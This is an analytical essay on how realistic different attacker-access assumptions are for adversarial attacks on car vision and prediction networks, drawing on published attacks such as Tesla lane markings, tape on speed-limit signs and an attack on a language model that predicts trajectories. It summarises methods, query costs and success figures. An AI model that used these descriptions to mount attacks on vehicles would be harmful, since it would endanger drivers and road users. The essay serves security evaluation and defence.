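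The experiment in that paper attacked a language model that takes a text description of traffic and predicts where a vehicle will go. The attack altered one number about one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed, by up to 10%. The average error in the predicted position four seconds ahead rose from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The F1 score for predicted lane changes, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 92 to 81. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so the attack depended on the attacker's ability to query the model and learn from its outputs.

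Those answers were predicted positions and manoeuvres, not class probabilities. The researchers also ran the model on their own server, so they did not test whether a person with a second car could have sent it the same queries. A car's owner can choose what its camera sees, but would also need access to the car's computer to feed in an exact digital input and read the model's raw output.

The same-car argument has a weakness, because someone who gets far enough into the computer to read the scores may also be able to copy the weights. That person would then be a white-box attacker and wouldn't need score-based methods. The score-based model fits best where the maker has protected the weights but left the outputs readable, as Cylance did with its logs.

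The argument also depends on both cars having the same software. Proofpoint said its newer engine was not susceptible to the researchers' method because its scoring model kept changing. Car software changes less often, but an update between the private tests and the attack could still replace the network. The attacker would then have only an ordinary transfer attack, though the old and new networks might be very similar.

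### Searching before anything is placed by the road

A passing car is a poor target for an attack that needs hundreds of queries. Recent papers avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker makes all the queries in advance.

In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied networks that map the road's edges from a car's cameras while it drives. They assume a "realistic offline setting", in which the attacker has no live access to the victim's car. The attacker can query the network but cannot see its gradients in attacks that dazzle the cameras with a light. They assume full white-box access for attacks with printed patches.

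*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the offline stage in more detail. The attacker has already collected sensor data at the chosen place and knows what map the victim's model normally produces there. They submit digitally altered versions of this data and observe how the predicted map changes. They place near-infrared lights beside the road only after this stage, and then need no further feedback.

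Hu and colleagues attacked three published map-building models on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. When they tried to hide a turn, the share of scenes in which the planner could not reach its goal rose by 25 to 28 percentage points compared with unaltered images. When they tried to make a turn appear too early, the share of unsafe planned paths rose by 19 to 20 points. They also produced both kinds of map error on a test car. Lou and colleagues also did road tests, using a customised car that ran a published model called MapTR.

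These results make a good case that an attacker can separate the search from the attack. Access to the model's probabilities is still an assumption. Researchers can freely query a published model that they run themselves, but someone who buys a car has to find a way to read the probabilities from its perception system.

A predicted map consists of points, so the attacker can measure how far a road edge has moved after each change. That distance guides the search as a falling margin between class scores would, although it isn't a probability. A sign recognition system that displays only "stop" gives no such guidance, so an offline search against it would need either its internal scores or a label-only method.

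The table sets out how these studies account for the attacker's access and what the attacker gets back.

| Study | Target | How the attacker gets access | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Road-sign classifier | No interface named | Class probabilities |
| *Adversarial Universal Stickers* | Road-sign classifier | No interface named | "Predictions" |
| Panebianco and colleagues | Classifier of animal photographs | Public image-recognition services | Confidence scores |
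| *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* | Language model that predicts a vehicle's path | Another vehicle with the same or a similar model, or a cloud service | Predicted positions and lane changes |
| Lou and colleagues | Map-building network | Offline queries, source of access not specified | Predicted road map |
| Hu and colleagues | Map-building network | Offline queries, source of access not specified | Predicted road map |

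Only Panebianco and colleagues point to existing interfaces that return class scores, and those belong to online services. In the papers that explain how someone might query a vehicle's model, the attacker reads outputs other than class scores.

### Planning for a leak

Critics can fairly reply that an attacker's access to a car's scores is still an assumption. Wang and colleagues, who tested commercial sign recognition, note that such systems are closed to the public and that nobody has an effective general method for reverse-engineering them.

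Those who favour the score-based model can argue that a careful manufacturer should not rely on the probabilities staying hidden. Cars stay on the road for years, and owners, repairers and suppliers all handle them. One readable log or forgotten developer setting could expose the probabilities, and the manufacturer may not find out until somebody publishes the exposure. Proofpoint's scores were visible in email headers before outside researchers showed how to exploit them.

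*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* focuses on score-based attacks partly because they are harder to defend against than label-only ones. This is another sensible reason to test with them, regardless of how likely a particular car is to leak its scores.

This reply is convincing as advice to manufacturers, but it weakens the original claim that a real attacker can see a vehicle's probabilities to the claim that one might be able to. The same caution could also justify planning for stolen weights. Supporters of the score-based model can respond that scores are more likely to leak, because outputs have to leave the model to be useful and weights do not. That is plausible, but it depends on how real cars handle their data, which can't be determined from the leaks that MITRE documents in email and antivirus software.

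## The case that a vehicle shows an attacker less than that

An attacker who relies on a production car's dashboard sees far less than a list of probabilities. Wang and colleagues observed how four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, displayed stop signs and speed limits. What the cars displayed, and when, depended on what a driver needs to know about each type of sign, and they did not generally show live detection results.

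Three of the cars could read speed limits, and each displayed a new limit only once half its body had passed the sign, rather than when the camera first detected the sign. Wang and colleagues find this sensible, because a new limit applies from the sign onwards, and a driver who saw a higher limit early might speed up too soon.

Of the two cars that could read stop signs, one kept a detected stop sign on the display until it had passed the sign. To find out how long the cars retain a detection, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still retained the detection after a minute. The fourth, which read only stop signs, had lost it by the first check at 20 seconds, so its display may follow current detections more closely.

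### One late label per pass

The table shows what three attackers would learn from an altered stop sign in a car that keeps its detections in memory. The cases are invented, but the last column follows the behaviour Wang and colleagues observed.

| What happens inside the car | Attacker who sees scores | Attacker who sees a label for every frame | Attacker who sees the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
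| The probability of "stop" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 in every frame | The alteration helped a great deal | "Stop" in every frame | A stop sign |
| The software misses the sign for most of the approach but detects it for one second | When the alteration worked, and by how much | When the alteration worked | A stop sign |
| The software never detects the sign | The alteration worked throughout | The alteration worked throughout | No sign |

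An attacker watching the dashboard can't distinguish an alteration that nearly worked from one that did nothing. The speed limit display is a little more informative, because a wrong number shows the attacker which class the classifier chose. But the number appears only after the approach is over, without a score or the distance at which the car read the sign.

A dashboard also gives an attacker less information than label-only attacks in the research literature rely on. HopSkipJump and similar attacks compare the labels of pictures that differ in tiny, exactly known ways. A dashboard gives one label for a whole approach, and no two approaches produce the same pictures, so a label near the decision boundary could change because a cloud passed over. If the dashboard is the attacker's only source of information, even the published label-only results are optimistic about what the attacker can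 achieve.

### Attackers who see only labels

In 2018, soon after the first score-based attacks, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that real systems are often more restrictive than the usual black-box model, which assumes unlimited queries and full scores. Google Cloud Vision, an online image-labelling service, returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and these scores did not add up to 1. Google Photos labelled users' pictures without giving scores.

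Their label-only setting includes systems that return several labels in order of probability. An attacker can then get some sense of progress, without seeing any scores, by watching a label move up the list. A dashboard that shows a single sign doesn't reveal this ranking.

Panebianco and colleagues argued for the score-based attacker by pointing to online services that return scores. Ilyas and colleagues cited online services that return fewer scores or none to argue for more restricted attackers. Both descriptions are accurate, but they can't establish what a car reveals to an attacker because none of the examples is a vehicle.

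Researchers still use the label-only model. In *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on targeted attacks, the label-only attacker also has at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls label-only attacks "the most realistic threat model", but says they often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Shortly afterwards it applies much the same description to label-only and score-based attacks together. In such passages, "realistic" usually means that an attack needs little information, but such an attack can still need far more queries than a car would allow.

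*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the label-only model outside image classification, to software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. The attacker drives near the victim on a slightly altered path, so that the victim's software predicts a turn or a change of speed that isn't coming. As in the Boundary Attack, the search starts from a path that already misleads the software and moves it closer to the original path, using only yes-or-no answers.

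Li and colleagues tested two prediction models on two public driving datasets, using 100 scenes for each combination and 1,000 queries per scene. The attack created a false impression of the vehicle's intentions in 76% to 81% of cases, or 41% when the model had map information. The altered paths stayed within about half a metre of the originals on average. The attack also outperformed a version of SimBA, but the researchers limited SimBA to the range of changes their attack had found, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

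These results are weaker evidence about real attackers than the label-only description suggests. The attack uses only a yes-or-no answer from each query, which is "yes" when the predicted path is wrong by more than a set distance, such as an average of 2 metres to one side. To compute that answer, the researchers needed the model's full predicted path and the path the vehicle really took. A driver in the next lane can't see the predicted path or the answer.

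### Attacks prepared without the target

Wang and colleagues went further and tested only transfer attacks, because commercial systems are closed and they knew of no general way to reverse-engineer them. Earlier researchers who reported fooling commercial cars had also used transfer attacks, so the same set-up allowed a direct check of those results. They prepared their patterns on two publicly available types of detector, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and used the dashboard only to judge the outcome. Few of the patterns worked on the cars, as much because of the cars' memory as because of the attacks themselves.

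An attacker can try to improve a transfer attack by preparing it on several substitute models at once, known as an ensemble, and then using a few queries to adjust it to the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that adjusts only the weight given to each substitute, so with 20 substitutes it searches over 20 numbers instead of the roughly 150,000 in a typical image. A successful targeted attack took an average of three queries, at least 30 times fewer than with earlier methods. If similar results held for cars, the small number of answers available from a vehicle would be much less of an obstacle.

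Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results hold more generally. Their benchmark, *TransferBench*, covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The substitutes have similar designs to the target in some settings and come from different model families in others. Some targets have been hardened against adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues compared eight ensemble attacks published between 2019 and 2025, including the three-query one, with simple baselines that don't use the target's answers to improve the attack.

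Brau and colleagues found that using queries to refine the attack brought "little to no benefit". Attackers did better when they weighted all the substitute models equally and queried the target only to check whether an image had worked. Success depended mostly on how closely the substitutes resembled the target, and it fell sharply when the substitutes and the target came from different model families. Hardened targets remained difficult to attack with any of the methods.

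Hiding the scores may therefore make little difference to an attacker with good substitutes, because a label is enough to check whether an attack has worked. This supports planning for transfer attackers and attackers who see only labels. But the same result suggests that such attackers will struggle against a closed system, since they don't know which substitutes resemble it. *Off the Rails* (2026) found something similar in driving software. It prepared a camera pattern on each of four planning models and tried it on the other three. The patterns had almost no effect on models with a different architecture and some effect on models from the same family.

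*TransferBench* provides much less evidence about purely score-based attacks such as Square Attack, which another benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (2023), treats as a separate family. Brau and colleagues measured what queries add for an attacker who already has several substitutes, so their finding doesn't mean scores are useless to an attacker who has none.

Even with substitutes, scores can be valuable if the attacker has enough queries. They were when Suya and colleagues ran Square Attack on images that had failed to transfer. The two findings are compatible if a handful of scores adds little to a good substitute while hundreds or thousands add a lot. That is plausible, although the two teams used different models and methods. If so, a maker of vehicle perception systems would need to know how many scores an attacker could collect, as well as whether any are visible.

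### What repeated passes can reveal

Supporters of the score-based model can reply that a study of dashboards can't rule out leaks through a vehicle's other channels.

They can also point out that a late label is still feedback, and that someone with a car can collect it as often as they like. Wang and colleagues, for example, had no access to the cars' software. They moved a sign in and out of view, watched the display, and discovered that three of the systems remember signs, and for how long.

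Two older projects also show that attackers can learn from such feedback. In 2020 McAfee, a computer security company, described tests on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance. McAfee's researchers designed stickers that fooled their own classifier and found that the stickers also fooled the Teslas. They then removed stickers, checking the speed limit on the car's display after each change. Eventually a single short strip of tape was enough to make the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The display never gave a score, but it showed whether each simpler version still worked.

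Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes similar work at Ben-Gurion University, where researchers used a drone to project false speed limit signs in front of a car with a Mobileye 630 Pro. The device's notifications to the driver showed that it ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size. It could accept a sign projected for a tenth of a second.

These cases are convincing evidence that a closed system can leak useful information through its display. They don't support the score-based model, because the researchers saw only labels. The researchers also started with an idea of what might matter, such as the shape of a sign or the number of stickers, and changed one visible feature at a time, so they needed few queries. The algorithms in the query tables adjust thousands of pixel values and would need far more. The cameras were also old. McAfee found that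 a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest system did not appear to be susceptible, although its testing of that car was "very limited".

### Screens that show confidence

The reply would be stronger if some car displayed its confidence in what it detects, but ordinary driver displays seem to show only the result. According to *See what the car sees*, from the Volkswagen Group's software company CARIAD, Audi's digital cockpit draws lane markings and other road users and shows the status of functions such as traffic sign recognition. According to *Display and control*, a page of Kia's owner's manual, the highway assistance display gives yes-or-no indications of whether the system has detected a lane and whether there is a vehicle ahead.

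One aftermarket driver-assistance device shows a ball on its screen that rises and turns green as the software's confidence increases. Because this is a single indicator for the whole scene, an attacker might learn from it that something in view had lowered the system's confidence, but not that the score for "yield" was rising relative to the score for "stop".

Developer tools have shown more. Electrek's *A rare look at what Tesla Autopilot can see and interpret* reported in 2018 on debugging pictures that hackers had obtained from Tesla's driver-assistance software. Each picture came with a list of tracked objects, with the system's confidence that each object existed and the probability that it would be an obstacle. A stopped work truck had an obstacle rating of 25%. Tesla owners who decoded other footage found a percentage next to each road user's type, such as "truck" or "pedestrian",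 and guessed that it was the software's confidence in that type. If they were right, the percentage is close to a top-class score, but for road users rather than signs.

A hacker known as "green" later switched on a hidden Tesla mode that overlays live detections on the camera images. Electrek noted that Tesla did not offer this mode to consumers. *Tesla Full Self-Driving Code Contains Secret "Augmented Reality View"* (Tangermann, 2020) quoted the hacker's remark that the system gave only a "31% probability of indoors". A production car's own software therefore displayed a probability on a screen while the car was running, but that probability described the surroundings, not a sign.

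There appears to be no public example of a driver display or developer mode that shows class probabilities for road signs. But the Tesla cases show that a production car's software can make confidence values available to development tools, and that determined owners can reach those tools.

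## The case for assuming the attacker knows everything

A manufacturer that relies on hidden weights or probabilities has to keep them hidden in every car it sells, for as long as those cars are on the road. Security engineers generally advise against depending on such a secret. Their reasoning goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

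The key is an exception because it is short and easy to change. An army that loses a key can issue a new one, but if its cipher depends on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system once the design leaks.

### Which secrets a defender may keep

Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They advise anyone who designs a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works, and they consider it unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret even under a black-box threat model. They do allow small secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace them if they leak and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the vector by subtraction.

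The weights of a car's vision network are a poor secret by this standard. If they leaked, the manufacturer would have to train and validate a new network and install it in every affected car, and adversarial examples made for the old network might still work on the new one. Attackers may also be able to learn much about the model by querying it, as researchers did when they trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter on its leaked scores. Gupta and Passerone include model extraction and side-channel attacks among eight ways to attack a vehicle's vision system, but the list doesn't show how often either has succeeded against a production car.

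Some researchers who reject secrecy as a defence still accept a threat model with less than full access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrates attacks on seven defences, recommends that the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model, though the weights may stay secret. A score-based attacker who also knows the architecture and training algorithm would meet this minimum.

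Worst-case testing can also reveal failures that could occur without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. If a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, rare combinations of dirt, glare and shadow probably won't either.

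### Driving models that anyone can download

Anyone can already get full access to some driving software. In November 2016, comma.ai published the code for openpilot, its driver-assistance software, along with plans for the hardware (Fortune, 2016). Owners install openpilot in ordinary cars using an add-on device, and by 2026 it supported more than 325 car models and had more than 30,000 users. The March 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe the design and training of a new driving model that comma.ai had already added to the public code.

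*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research lab KE:SAI, notes that driving models' weights have traditionally been closed. Published weights have since become more common. KE:SAI released a camera-only driving model with its weights, code and full training recipe, and anyone with a server of eight high-end graphics processors can repeat the training in under a day. The chipmaker NVIDIA had already released the weights of its Alpamayo 1 driving model, but not the 80,000 hours of driving data used to train it.

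NVIDIA's later and larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, comes with a licence that lets car makers adapt it and use it commercially. NVIDIA has extended this licence to the whole Alpamayo family, which has passed 500,000 downloads. The company intends Alpamayo 2 Super mainly for development in the cloud, where a manufacturer can use it to train a smaller model for the car. A model in the car has to work within the onboard computer's limits on processing power and response time, which NVIDIA discusses in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

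Alpamayo 2 Edge, a more recent model, narrows the gap between the published version and the one in the car. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists it among NVIDIA's open models and describes it as compact enough to run in the vehicle. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced that it was extending the model to industrial vehicles and several kinds of robot.

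These releases show that a maker of driving software can't assume its model is secret, but they don't show that the weights of factory-fitted sign recognition are public. A manufacturer can adapt an open model with its own data and keep the result private. An attacker would then have a model similar to the car's, which could still be useful because *TransferBench* found that the success of a transfer attack depends mostly on how closely the substitute resembles the target. However, the open models plan a path or choose driving actions, so they may reveal little about a separate network that reads speed limits.

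*Beyond Crash*, the 2026 study of an attacker who shows patterns on a screen at the back of a car, assumes that the attacker can infer the likely architecture of the victim's driving software from the make and model of the victim's car and from public information. The gray-box attacker can obtain the software's weights in the same way but has no access to its live outputs. The black-box attacker has no weights and relies on transfer. Neither attacker knows the victim's planned route.

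The threat model leaves out how an attacker who knows a car's make would get the weights of its perception model. This would be easy for openpilot, which is open-source, if the attacker knew which version the victim had installed. For a closed system, access to the weights remains an assumption, as does access to the scores.

### When gradients mislead the tester

A manufacturer that accepts Kerckhoffs's principle will test its classifier with full, or white-box, access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this as the most common choice in robustness research, because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. But a failed attack may mean only that the attack was poor. One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but does not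 remove the adversarial examples.

Suppose a tester darkens part of a stop sign by increasing amounts. The table gives invented margins for two classifiers.

| Strength of the change | Margin of an ordinary classifier | Margin of a masked classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 8 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The ordinary classifier's margin falls steadily, so a gradient-based attack can follow the slope down from the start. The masked classifier's margin is flat up to a strength of 6 and then drops steeply. A gradient-based attack therefore has no slope to follow at the start, and the tester may conclude that the classifier is robust. But both classifiers misread the sign at a strength of 8, and a tester who tried that strength directly and read the scores would discover the failure.

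ZOO, a score-based attack that relies on very small changes to the image, could get stuck on the same flat stretch. Square Attack makes large changes from the start, so it depends much less on the slope at any one point.

A flat stretch can arise simply because a classifier is very confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain this with cross-entropy, a common loss equal to minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If z_i is the raw output for class i, p_i its probability and y the correct class, the gradient of the loss is

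(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over all classes i other than y.

When p_y is close to 1, p_y − 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient is nearly zero. Suppose the raw outputs for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" are 3, 1 and 0, which give "stop" a probability of 0.84. Multiplying all three outputs by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but single-precision arithmetic then rounds the probability of "stop" to 1 and the other two to 0, so the calculated gradient is exactly zero.

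Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 81.3% of unaltered images. A gradient-based attack using cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but a set of more varied attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, made a standard gradient-based attack far more effective.

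Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for new defences. It combines two versions of a standard gradient-based attack, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein included Square Attack because it uses no gradients and so tends to succeed where the others fail.

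AutoAttack was tested on 49 classifiers without random components, taken from recent papers. In 48 cases it found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and in 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the score-based Square Attack was the most effective. The defence's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The best gradient-based attack reduced this to 32.3%, FAB had no effect, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

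An attack that can use gradients should normally beat one that can't. On the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested, gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 59.5%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it only to 66.6%. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack does better.

Square Attack can also come close to the worst case. One MNIST classifier has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% against any attack within a set pixel limit. The best gradient-based attack cut its accuracy to 94.88%, while Square Attack cut it to 93.97%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.65 percentage points.

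Square Attack can also miss weaknesses in a classifier. Random components make a classifier's scores vary between identical queries, so it is harder to determine whether a change helped the attack. On one such classifier, Square Attack reduced accuracy only from 82.4% to 78.6%, while a gradient-based attack reduced it to 48.8%. Defences that round or cut off the scores can also stop Square Attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack. Transfer attacks are another check, since *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that an attacker can avoid masked gradients by preparing the attack on a substitute model.

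A vehicle maker has reason to run score-based attacks even if its cars never reveal probabilities to outsiders. Its testers already have the scores and can use the attacks to check the quality of their evaluation. The attacks' success rate does not show whether an attacker could obtain the same scores.

### Whether worst-case testing exaggerates the danger

One objection is that few people, if any, will attack a car with complete knowledge of its software, so planning for them overstates the risk and takes money from more common problems. Carlini and colleagues give this some support. They doubt that attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and they write that if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause are not serious, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable.

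The results from Croce and Hein give an idea of the possible loss. Their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 10.3% of unaltered images and 40.5% of attacked ones. Another classifier, whose defence had failed almost completely, misclassified 6.2% and 99.7%. If every error is equally bad, the robust classifier is better only when attackers have altered more than about 6.5% of the images, or one in 15. The trade would be justified only if cars encountered attacked signs very often.

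The comparison is rough because the images are small photographs of animals and vehicles, the two classifiers differ in more than their defences, and an attacker would choose the errors that do the most harm. A missed stop sign at a busy junction could matter more than many misread parking signs. Even so, the objection is a good argument against hardening a classifier regardless of the drawbacks.

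The objection to assuming a fully informed attacker is weaker when the assumption is used only for testing. A manufacturer already has the weights, and running AutoAttack takes about as much computing as the evaluations researchers were already doing. Testing doesn't change the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, and the manufacturer can decide afterwards whether the results justify an expensive defence.

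Supporters of worst-case testing can also reply that white-box and black-box tests measure different things. A thorough white-box test estimates the most harm any attacker could do to the classifier within the stated limits. A black-box test shows how much of that harm someone with less access could cause, which helps to estimate how likely that harm is. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people have that access and want to use it, which neither test measures.

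The white-box figure is an upper limit on the harm only if there is a proof, as with the MNIST classifier. Otherwise it is an estimate that a better attack could raise. The figure also covers only the kinds of change the tester allowed, so a good result against tiny pixel changes doesn't show that the classifier would withstand a large sticker.

The two approaches also treat an attacker's effort differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if it merely makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. This is sensible when the attacker has a private copy of the model and plenty of time. But if the attacker has to drive past a sign for every query, a defence that multiplies the number of queries by ten could make the attack impractical.

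A manufacturer whose classifier does badly in the white-box test but well against attackers with less access is relying at least partly on secrecy. It may reasonably accept that reliance for a dashboard display that only informs the driver, and reject it for a system that brakes or accelerates in response to a sign.

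## What reading a real system's scores has taken, and what each query costs

Researchers have read a neural network's scores inside a production car in at least two published studies. Both teams used the same Tesla model with the same software and needed deep access to the car's driving computer to read the scores.

### One score from a rain classifier

The earlier study is Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, worked on a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. In that car, a camera and a neural network served as the rain sensor. The network took an image of the windscreen and returned a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of moisture on the glass. Other software combined this score with the driver's sensitivity setting to decide whether to start the wipers.

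When a classifier has only two possible answers, a score-based attacker needs only one number, because a score of 0.01 for "wet" means 0.99 for "dry". The team gives 0.25 as an example of the threshold that an altered image had to reach. With that threshold, the wipers would stay still at both 0.01 and 0.24, and only someone reading the score would know that the second image had almost worked.

The researchers could read the score only because they already controlled the driving computer, which let them submit their own images and see the network's output. They still had to treat the network as a black box, because Tesla had compiled some of its layers in a private form. They had scores but no usable gradients, which partly answers the objection that anyone who can read a car's scores can probably copy the weights too. A team with more time, however, might have reconstructed the network.

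Each trial took at least a second, because the team had to upload an image to the car and wait for the answer. They tried ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores, and an attack that trains a substitute model, but found both too slow. The car's camera images were 1,280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million values. Estimating the full gradient once with ZOO would take two queries per value, or about four weeks at one second per query.

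A search that used only the score, without estimating gradients, was fast enough. It raised the score from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with barely visible changes, and the wipers started running fast. The finding that standard methods were too slow applies to those available in early 2019. Square Attack, which needs far fewer queries, appeared later that year.

The team fed the altered image into the computer just before the network, bypassing the camera, and could not reproduce it in front of the car. They then searched using pictures on a screen outside the car and found one that had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. This is better evidence for the score-based threat model than the digital result, because the picture reached the network through the car's own camera.

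Tencent Keen Security Lab adds that an attacker could use such a picture without breaking into the victim's car. This is the same-car argument again, but the lab lists only one test car, so it is an inference that the picture would work on a second car.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its findings. Tesla objected that the team had placed a television directly in front of the windscreen, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and said the result was not a safety or security issue. It pointed out that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could switch to manual. On the team's control of the computer, Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before the lab reported this research. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of it.

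Tesla's objection to the television is reasonable. The lab suggested that a display by the road or on the car in front could have the same effect, but reported testing neither. The security updates matter more for the score-based threat model, because an update that blocks access to the computer also blocks access to the scores. An owner could refuse updates to keep access, but other cars might no longer use the network the owner was studying.

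### A lane study that called itself black-box

In 2021, an overlapping team studied the lane-detection network in the same car model and software version (Jing, Tang and colleagues, *Too Good to Be Safe*). For each camera image, the network returned a 640 by 416 grid of values, which the team interpreted as its confidence that each point belonged to a lane line. An attacker with this access receives about 266,000 numbers per query, compared with one from the rain classifier.

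The 2019 study had already examined lane detection. Hiding a real lane line from the car required changes that a driver would probably notice, and the lab concluded that the function was robust against this attack. Making the car detect a line that wasn't there took only a few small markings on the road. Jing and colleagues automated the search for such markings, using the confidence values to guide it. In a test at about 40 km/h, the car followed a false line until it was 5.1 metres off course, in the oncoming lane.

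Tesla responded to the 2019 lane finding by saying that drivers can easily override the system with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In 2021 it confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the markings could change the car's behaviour. It again stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

The researchers doubted that even an attentive driver could react in time. They estimated that the car would take 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, while drivers need 1.2 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. The 0.918-second estimate looks optimistic for the attacker, because a car at 40 km/h travels only about ten metres in that time and would have to turn sharply enough to move one metre sideways for every two metres it travelled. A gentler swerve would give the driver more time, though perhaps still not much.

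Jing and colleagues place their attacker in a "black-box setting". The attacker owns a car of the same model as the victim's but starts with no knowledge of how its lane detection works. To run the attack, however, the team first reverse-engineered the car's firmware, the software built into its computer, to locate the network's input and output. They also found a file describing the network's architecture, from which they learned the size of the output. They did not use the weights or any gradients.

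Whether "black-box" fits depends on which system the word describes. It fits reasonably well under the model-level definition that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use, since the search itself needed only the model's inputs and outputs. It doesn't fit under the definitions in *SoK*, the 2022 survey of security in autonomous driving, where a black-box attacker has no access to anything inside the vehicle and one who knows part of it is gray-box. The team's access is also gray-box under NIST's definitions.

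The most accurate description of this attack is a score-based search by people with grey-box knowledge of the car. Besides a car and some patience, it required specialists who could take apart unfamiliar software, and the search took less effort than that work. Calling the attack only "black-box" could lead readers to misjudge the threat by leaving out the need for this expertise.

### From queries to hours

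Query counts can be converted into time using the one-second trial in the Tesla study. The table does this for a parked car whose owner can submit images directly, and for an attacker who must drive past a real sign for each query, assuming two minutes per drive. The last column gives a well-known attack with a similar query count. These attacks used stored photographs, so their counts indicate only the scale.

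| Queries | One second each | Two minutes each | Attack with a similar count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | About a minute | 2.4 hours | Square Attack, untargeted, all scores |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 33 hours | SimBA, untargeted, all scores |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 14 days | Ilyas and colleagues, targeted, all scores |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 139 days | Boundary Attack, untargeted, label-only |
| 2.7 million | 31 days | 10 years | Ilyas and colleagues, targeted, label-only |

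Someone with a parked car and control of its computer could run most of these attacks. At about a second per query, ten thousand queries would take an evening and a hundred thousand a little over a day. The attacker might be the owner, a security laboratory or a criminal group that bought a car for the purpose. Their main expense would be the car and the expertise to get at the scores, and they could make the queries without anyone outside knowing.

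Hiding the scores but leaving the labels readable would therefore slow such a person down but not necessarily stop them. The slowest attack in the table would take a month, which is a strong deterrent but doesn't make the attack impossible.

A query can take much less than a second. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, note that a model running locally on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second, so 100,000 queries would take less than 17 minutes. But anyone who had moved a car's network onto their own hardware would probably have its weights too.

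None of this helps someone who wants to run the search on a stranger's moving car. If the car's camera can read a sign from 50 metres away, a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches the sign in 3.6 seconds, which leaves time for three queries at the speed of the Tesla study. The camera records many more frames, but the attacker would have to change the sign between frames to learn anything from comparing them. The attacker also can't read the scores of a car they don't control. At most, the dashboard would show a delayed label, which only the people inside could see.

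Waiting for more cars would hardly help the attacker, since the next one may have different software and will approach in slightly different light. Some researchers therefore assume that the attacker can't query the target model at all. In *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, the attacker also can't see the model's parameters, and has to rely on substitute models or on manipulations chosen in advance.

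### Attacks on live image services

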